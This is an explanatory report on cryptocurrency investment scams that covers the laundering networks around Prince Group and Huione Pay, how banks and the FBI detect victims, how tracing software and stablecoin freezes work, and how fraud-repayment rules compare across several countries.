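Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, ran one of the largest pig-butchering operations ever uncovered, according to TRM Labs. In October 2025, US prosecutors charged its chairman, Chen Zhi, with money laundering conspiracy, alleging that he directed forced-labour scam compounds across Cambodia. The United States and Britain sanctioned the group at the same time. The US Treasury also listed 117 affiliated businesses, most of them offshore shell companies with no apparent business activity.

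Prosecutors allege that the group laundered money partly through two Bitcoin mining companies. Miners run computers that process Bitcoin transactions, and the network pays them in new coins. A gang that spends stolen money on machines and electricity therefore receives coins that have had no previous owner. The United States seized 127,271 bitcoin, worth about $15 billion at the time, and TRM linked a substantial part of it to one of these companies, Lubian. But the ledger doesn't show anyone buying machines or paying electricity bills, so TRM couldn't trace the whole route from the victims.

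Other money went through Huione Pay, a payment company in the Huione Group, which also owned the Huione Guarantee marketplace. TRM found that an escrow service linked to Prince Group sent almost 80% of its funds to Huione Pay's wallets. Huione Pay exchanged cryptocurrency for ordinary money and ran eight branches in Cambodia, according to FinCEN's *Proposed Amendment to the Definition of Huione Group* (2026). It also had a shop inside a scam compound called #8 Park.

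FinCEN's dates and TRM's figures for Huione Pay's monthly receipts show how it responded to pressure:

| Date | Event | Received that month |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Cambodia revokes Huione Pay's licence | Not given |
| May 2025 | FinCEN proposes cutting Huione Group off from US banks | Not given |
| July 2025 | Receipts peak | About $4.7 billion |
| October 2025 | Prince Group sanctions; FinCEN's ban becomes final | Not given |
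| November 2025 | H-Pay signs have replaced Huione Pay's | About $803 million |
| December 2025 | Withdrawals stop after an apparent bank run | About $100 million |

Huione Pay had its biggest month after it had lost its licence and been publicly accused of laundering. By November, before withdrawals stopped, its receipts had fallen 83% from that peak. The October measures may well have scared away its customers and partners, but TRM says it isn't clear whether they caused the run.

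Huione Group as a whole received $39.6 billion in 2025, more than TRM's estimate for all crypto scams that year. That total does not measure scam losses, because the group also handled money stolen by North Korean hackers and the same dollars could pass through it more than once.

Much of the business tried to continue under another name. A journalist who contacted a Huione Pay hotline was told to use the app of a company called H-Pay. After the run, a note on H-Pay's door offered customers a "Huione Deferred Payment Plan". The managers of #8 Park made H-Pay the compulsory payment service inside the compound. In June 2026 FinCEN proposed extending its ban to H-Pay and "any successor entity", which would make the ban harder to escape through another name change. FinCEN (2026) accepted comments on the proposal until 2 August.

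The marketplace's sellers also moved, and according to RUSI, a British security think tank, Huione encouraged them to switch to Tudou Guarantee, in which it owned a large stake. Tudou handled another $14.6 billion before closing in early 2026 under pressure from Chinese police. Redbord told The Record that scam compounds then favoured Xinbi until the United States took action against it in September. He said launderers had moved more than $36 billion through it.

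Investigators have also kept pursuing Prince Group's money. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Further Dismantles Overseas Scam Operations Targeting Americans* announced sanctions on 35 more people and companies in June 2026. One of them, a Hong Kong asset manager, had received millions of dollars that officials traced to victims of crypto investment scams. The Treasury says governments worldwide have seized or frozen assets worth billions since the first sanctions.

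### What AI changes

TRM said in February that automation speeds up laundering, and its August report found no AI in ransomware gangs' on-chain laundering. The two statements are consistent because automation doesn't require AI. For example, a script can follow fixed rules to split $60,000 into 20 payments and send each through a different bridge.

The findings in the August report's other chapters are mostly consistent with this. TRM Labs writes that the laundering of hacked funds has changed far less than the hacking itself, and it found no evidence of AI in drug dealers' laundering or cash-outs. The chapter on scams doesn't cover AI's role in laundering, but scammers use many of the same bridges and swap services, so they probably have just as little need for AI.

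Launderers can change their methods without AI. Ransomware gangs' use of bridges grew by 66% over 2024 and 2025, while their use of mixers, which pool many people's coins to hide where they came from, fell by 37%. TRM attributes the change to enforcement and closer monitoring of risky services.

The harder task is finding accounts that can pay out ordinary money, which is the bottleneck TRM describes. Suppose banks investigate any new account that passes on more than $5,000 a day. A gang that wants to cash out $1 million a day without attracting attention then needs 200 accounts. AI can help the gang open more accounts with forged documents and faces, but it can't make each account handle more money.

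A gang can get around the bottleneck without AI by using a company like Huione Pay. It accepts billions of dollars a month and has a shop in the compound, so its customers don't have to recruit hundreds of mules. If AI brings scammers more victims but services like this become scarcer, launderers may be able to charge more, and the gang would keep less of each payment.

### What banks see before the payment

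Banks can sometimes spot a scam before any cryptocurrency changes hands. FinCEN's September 2026 analysis of 33,904 reports found that victims often empty their current and savings accounts, then sell investments and cash in pensions, and finally borrow. PYMNTS's *FinCEN Says Stopping Crypto Scams Means Catching How Customers Fund Them* describes a customer who withdrew nearly $150,000 from a retirement account, took out a personal loan, opened a credit line against his home and refinanced his mortgage. Lenders had twice turned him down for personal loans. He said he was following advice from someone he believed was a romantic partner.

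Exchanges and similar businesses filed 18,568 of the reports, covering $5.5 billion, and banks filed 13,810, covering $6.4 billion. Exchanges often saw customers send money to addresses linked to scammers, and sometimes saw several victims pay the same address, while banks saw where the money came from. A system that combined this information would have a much better chance of recognising Helen's payments as part of a scam.

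FinCEN describes the $12.7 billion in the reports as financial activity tied to suspected scams. It is not a total of thefts, although The Record describes it as money "stolen from Americans". A victim's bank and crypto exchange might each report the same $60,000, which would then count as $120,000. The reports also exclude scams that no institution noticed.

The Record writes that FinCEN received nearly 11% more reports each month than the month before. If reports had grown by 11% every month for 27 months, they would have increased almost 17-fold. The figure may instead be an average of monthly changes, which can be high when the monthly counts vary widely. The count also starts on the day in September 2023 when FinCEN asked institutions to watch for pig butchering, so some of the growth must come from staff learning what to report.

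About a quarter of the reports involved people over 60, so a bank that warned only its older customers would miss most victims, including some who lose everything.

Warnings sometimes work. FinCEN found cases in which banks talked customers out of paying or recalled money before the scammers could move it, PYMNTS reports. But banks often discovered the scam only after large losses, and neither PYMNTS nor The Record gives the share of warned customers who stopped. Some customers insisted they were following a trusted adviser but were reluctant to say much about that person. If a bank asks only whether they authorised the payment, they will truthfully say yes, so the question won't reveal the scam.

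Honest customers can behave similarly. Someone buying a house may sell investments, empty a savings account and apply for a loan in the same month, so the bank has to look at where the money goes next. A payment to a solicitor fits a house purchase, while a first payment to a crypto exchange doesn't.

### Operation Level Up

In early 2024 the FBI started Operation Level Up, which finds people caught in crypto investment scams and contacts them before they send more money. Investigators can identify these victims because payments to scam addresses often come from exchanges, which have their customers' names. According to KTVU's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report*, the operation notified 3,780 victims in 2025, and 78% of them did not know they were being scammed. The FBI referred 38 people to a specialist for suicide intervention.

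The FBI estimates that these warnings prevented $225.8 million in losses in 2025, or about $60,000 for each person it notified. If only the 78% who were unaware of the fraud would have kept paying, the saving was about $77,000 each. That is plausible, since the average complaint about crypto investment fraud involved roughly $117,000, but it is still an estimate of what people would have done without the warning. The FBI could test it by comparing what victims sent in the month after a warning with what similar victims sent while agents were still trying to reach them.

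Even if the $225.8 million figure is accurate, it is only about 3% of the $7.2 billion that Americans reported losing to crypto investment fraud that year. The programme seems to help each person it reaches a lot, but it reaches few people. Since 2024 it has notified just over 8,000 people and, by the FBI's estimate, saved more than $500 million.

The programme may be hard to expand because criminals also pose as police and run recovery scams, so someone who gets an unexpected call from the FBI about a scam has good reason to hang up and call the bureau's public number.

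### Stopping money that has already left

An FBI recovery team asks banks to freeze transfers that are still in the banking system. Security Point Break (2026) reports that the team handled 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion in 2025 and froze $679 million, or 58%. This is a good result for the cases it took on, but they were a small and probably favourable selection from more than a million complaints. The amount frozen was about 3% of all losses reported to the FBI that year.

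The same team can do less once the victim has bought cryptocurrency and sent it to a scammer. TRM's Beacon Network is meant to help at that stage by tracking the money. If police flag the address that received Helen's $60,000, the software tracks each later transfer. If some of the money reaches a member exchange, the exchange gets an alert and can hold the withdrawal. The network doesn't help if the thieves cash out through a broker who isn't a member, or if nobody flags the address in time. TRM's article on AI and crypto fraud gives no figure for how much money the network has stopped.

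The issuer of a stablecoin can freeze it even when no exchange is involved. Tether, which issues USDT, the largest stablecoin, can add an address to a blocklist in the program that runs the coin, which stops the holder from sending USDT from that address. In 2024 Tether, TRM Labs and TRON, the blockchain that carries much of the world's USDT, formed the T3 Financial Crime Unit to speed up such freezes. By April 2026 the unit had frozen more than $300 million across at least 23 countries, according to TRM Labs.

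The total T3 has frozen is less than 1% of the $35 billion that TRM estimates scams took in during 2025, even though T3's total covers a longer period and includes other crimes. Before frozen money can be returned, police still have to show whose it was, and the victims may live in a dozen countries.

The slow investigation of Prince Group led to a seizure about 50 times as large as everything T3 had frozen. A freeze stops a payment in transit, while the seizure took wealth that the group's chairman had allegedly built up over years. Still, the comparison suggests that a slow investigation can capture a large sum, at least when the thieves save some of what they steal.

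### How tracing software works

Tracing software uses the public ledger to try to work out which addresses share an owner. When one Bitcoin payment spends coins from two addresses, the sender normally needs the secret keys to both, so the software treats them as having one owner. This rule fails when strangers use a service that combines their payments. Ethereum and TRON payments usually come from a single address, so investigators rely more on behaviour, such as which address pays the fees for the others.

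The software then attaches names to these groups and follows money between them. When money crosses a bridge to another blockchain, the software looks for a payment of about the same size there shortly afterwards.

When criminals repeatedly move money by the same route, investigators can use software to look for new payments that follow it. TRM found that since August 2025 the ransomware gang Akira has sent each ransom through a new address, then through two collecting addresses, and then to the same exchange. But Akira had already used three other routes since 2023, so a pattern may be useful for only a few months.

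Mixed money is harder to trace, and the result can depend on an accounting rule. Suppose an address holds $40,000 from someone else when Helen's $60,000 arrives, and $50,000 then goes to an exchange. If the software assumes that the first money in is the first out, $10,000 of the payment is Helen's. If it divides the payment in proportion, $30,000 is hers. If it treats everything that touched stolen money as suspect, it will flag the whole $50,000. The ledger does not record which part of the payment was Helen's, and a court may not accept the software's rule.

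TRM Labs says AI can group wallets and trace funds across blockchains in minutes, work that used to take days. It says AI can also answer investigators' questions in plain language, translate foreign messages, and combine the ledger with company records and other sources. These are sensible uses, and language models are clearly good at some of them. But TRM sells this software, and it gives no error rates or timed comparisons with investigators working without AI to support its claims. TRM also says a person still makes the final decision.

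Faster tracing helps most when the rest of the process is fast too. If AI cuts tracing from two days to ten minutes but the exchange takes three days to answer a police request, thieves who move the money within 48 hours still get away.

### The cost of a false alarm

Few of the payments an exchange handles are scams, so even an accurate detector raises many false alarms. Suppose customers make a million withdrawals a month and 1,000 of them go to scammers. A detector that catches 90% of the scams and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments would produce 900 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, so 11 out of 12 alerts would be wrong. At 15 minutes per alert, checking them all would take about 2,700 hours a month, or the full-time work of 17 people.

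Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would leave 999 false alerts, so nearly half of all alerts would point to real scams. This improvement could help an exchange more than catching the last 10% of the scams.

The harm from a false alert depends on what the alert triggers. A warning delays an honest customer by a few seconds, although people who see one with every payment will stop reading them. A two-day hold can make someone miss a deadline. A mistaken freeze by a stablecoin issuer is worse, because the owner can't spend the coins anywhere until the issuer reverses it. It therefore makes sense to issue warnings on weak evidence but require much stronger evidence for freezes.

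TRM Labs points out that scammers can afford to fail, while banks and police have to justify each action they take.

### Who has to prevent or repay fraud

Technical tools are less effective if nobody is required to use them. Britain, Australia, Singapore and the EU have passed or agreed on new fraud rules since 2023, while the United States still relies mainly on older law. None of them gives someone in Helen's position a clear right to repayment.

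| Place | Banks | Telecoms companies | Online platforms | Would Helen get her money back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Must repay electronic transfers that the customer didn't authorise | Must block some illegal calls and texts; no general duty to repay | Broad immunity for what users post | Almost certainly not |
| Britain | Since October 2024, must repay most people tricked into a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 | Voluntary commitments; no duty to repay | Must reduce the risk of fraud or face fines; no duty to repay | No, because she paid her own exchange account |
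| European Union | Must repay unauthorised payments; under rules agreed in November 2025, also victims of scammers posing as their bank | Must cooperate with banks under the agreed rules | Under the agreed rules, may have to compensate banks if they knowingly leave fraudulent content up | Probably not |
| Australia | Under a 2025 law, must take reasonable steps against scams, with compensation possible if they don't | Same | Same, for the services the government designates | Possibly, if a company failed in its duties |
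| Singapore | Since December 2024, bear some phishing losses if they neglect set duties | Next in line if the bank did its part | Outside the repayment scheme, but the government can order anti-scam measures | No |

United States law treats a payment differently depending on whether the customer authorised it. If a thief steals Helen's password and empties her account, the transfer is unauthorised. If Helen sends the money herself, the law generally treats the payment as authorised, even though Daniel lied about what it was for. FinCEN encourages but doesn't require banks to share suspicions with each other, and protects them from being sued for doing so. A 2025 law also requires American stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze coins when lawfully ordered to, but doesn't make them repay victims.

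Britain protects bank customers much better. The sending and receiving banks split the repayment to a scam victim equally, which gives a bank that holds mules' accounts a reason to close them. Banks can refuse to repay customers who were grossly negligent, unless those customers were vulnerable. They can also delay a suspicious payment for several days while they investigate. But the scheme covers only transfers to someone else's account in Britain. In a crypto scam, the victim often sends money to an exchange account in their own name first, and the theft happens in the next transfer, which the scheme doesn't cover.

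The EU's agreed rules have a long transition period and don't yet apply. They cover scams in which someone poses as the customer's bank, so romance scams would not count. Banks would also be liable for losses if they failed to introduce required fraud checks, which could help some other victims.

Under Australia's law, liability depends on whether the companies met their duties. Banks, telecoms companies and the larger platforms can face fines of around A$50 million for serious failures, and victims can complain to an ombudsman. The duties apply to an industry only after the government has designated it and written detailed rules for it, a process that was still under way in 2026. Crypto exchanges are not in the first group of industries.

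Singapore's repayment scheme covers only phishing that tricks people into giving away their login details, so it leaves out victims who chose to pay. But since July 2025, police there can order banks to restrict the account of someone who refuses to believe they are being scammed, initially for up to 30 days. Of the measures in the five places, this one comes closest to what might have saved Helen's $60,000. It also takes away an adult's control of their own money because the police think that person is making a mistake.

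### Should platforms pay?

The case for making platforms compensate victims is strongest for advertisements. A platform is paid for each advertisement and can check who the advertiser is, while a bank sees only the victim's payment. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had projected in internal documents that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad. If it is even partly right, Meta has a financial reason to be lenient with these advertisers, and a duty to compensate victims would offset it.

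British banks make a related argument, because they repay victims of scams that mostly start elsewhere. According to UK Finance, their trade body, 70% of the 2024 cases in which people were tricked into transferring money began online. But those cases accounted for only 29% of the money lost, while the 16% that began with a phone call or text accounted for 36%. Charging online platforms by the number of cases would therefore make them pay much more than their share of the losses.

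Romance baiting is harder to blame on a platform. Daniel's first message was a friendly remark that no filter could sensibly have blocked. Such conversations often move to an encrypted app, where the company can't read them. By the time Helen paid, the fraud had involved a social network, a messaging app, a bank and an exchange, and any split of the repayment among them would be somewhat arbitrary. These repayment schemes don't include AI companies, which ban scammers' accounts voluntarily.

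Platforms also argue that liability would push them to block small businesses whose advertisements merely look suspicious. The EU's approach reduces this risk by making a platform pay only if it knew an advertisement was fraudulent and left it up. But platforms then have little reason to look for scams nobody has reported, and a scammer using AI can replace a removed advertisement within minutes.

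Evidence on whether repayment rules reduce fraud is limited. In the first nine months of Britain's scheme, banks returned 88% of the money lost in the cases it covers, compared with 67% of all such losses in 2023. The figures aren't fully comparable because the first excludes claims outside the scheme, but victims who qualify are clearly doing better. However, losses in the first half of 2025 were about 12% higher than a year earlier. The scheme may have prevented a larger rise, or it may have done little to deter scammers, who get paid whether or not a bank compensates the victim.

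Elsewhere, it is hard to credit the new rules with reducing scam losses. Reported losses in Australia fell by about a quarter in 2024, before its law passed. Losses in Singapore fell by about 13% in the first half of 2025, just after its scheme began, but most of the money was lost to types of scam the scheme doesn't cover.

The evidence on checking advertisers is more direct. Scam advertisements on Meta's services in Taiwan fell by about 90% after Taiwan began requiring platforms to verify advertisers, Reuters reported in December 2025, citing company documents. According to the documents, some of the blocked advertisements went to users in other countries instead.
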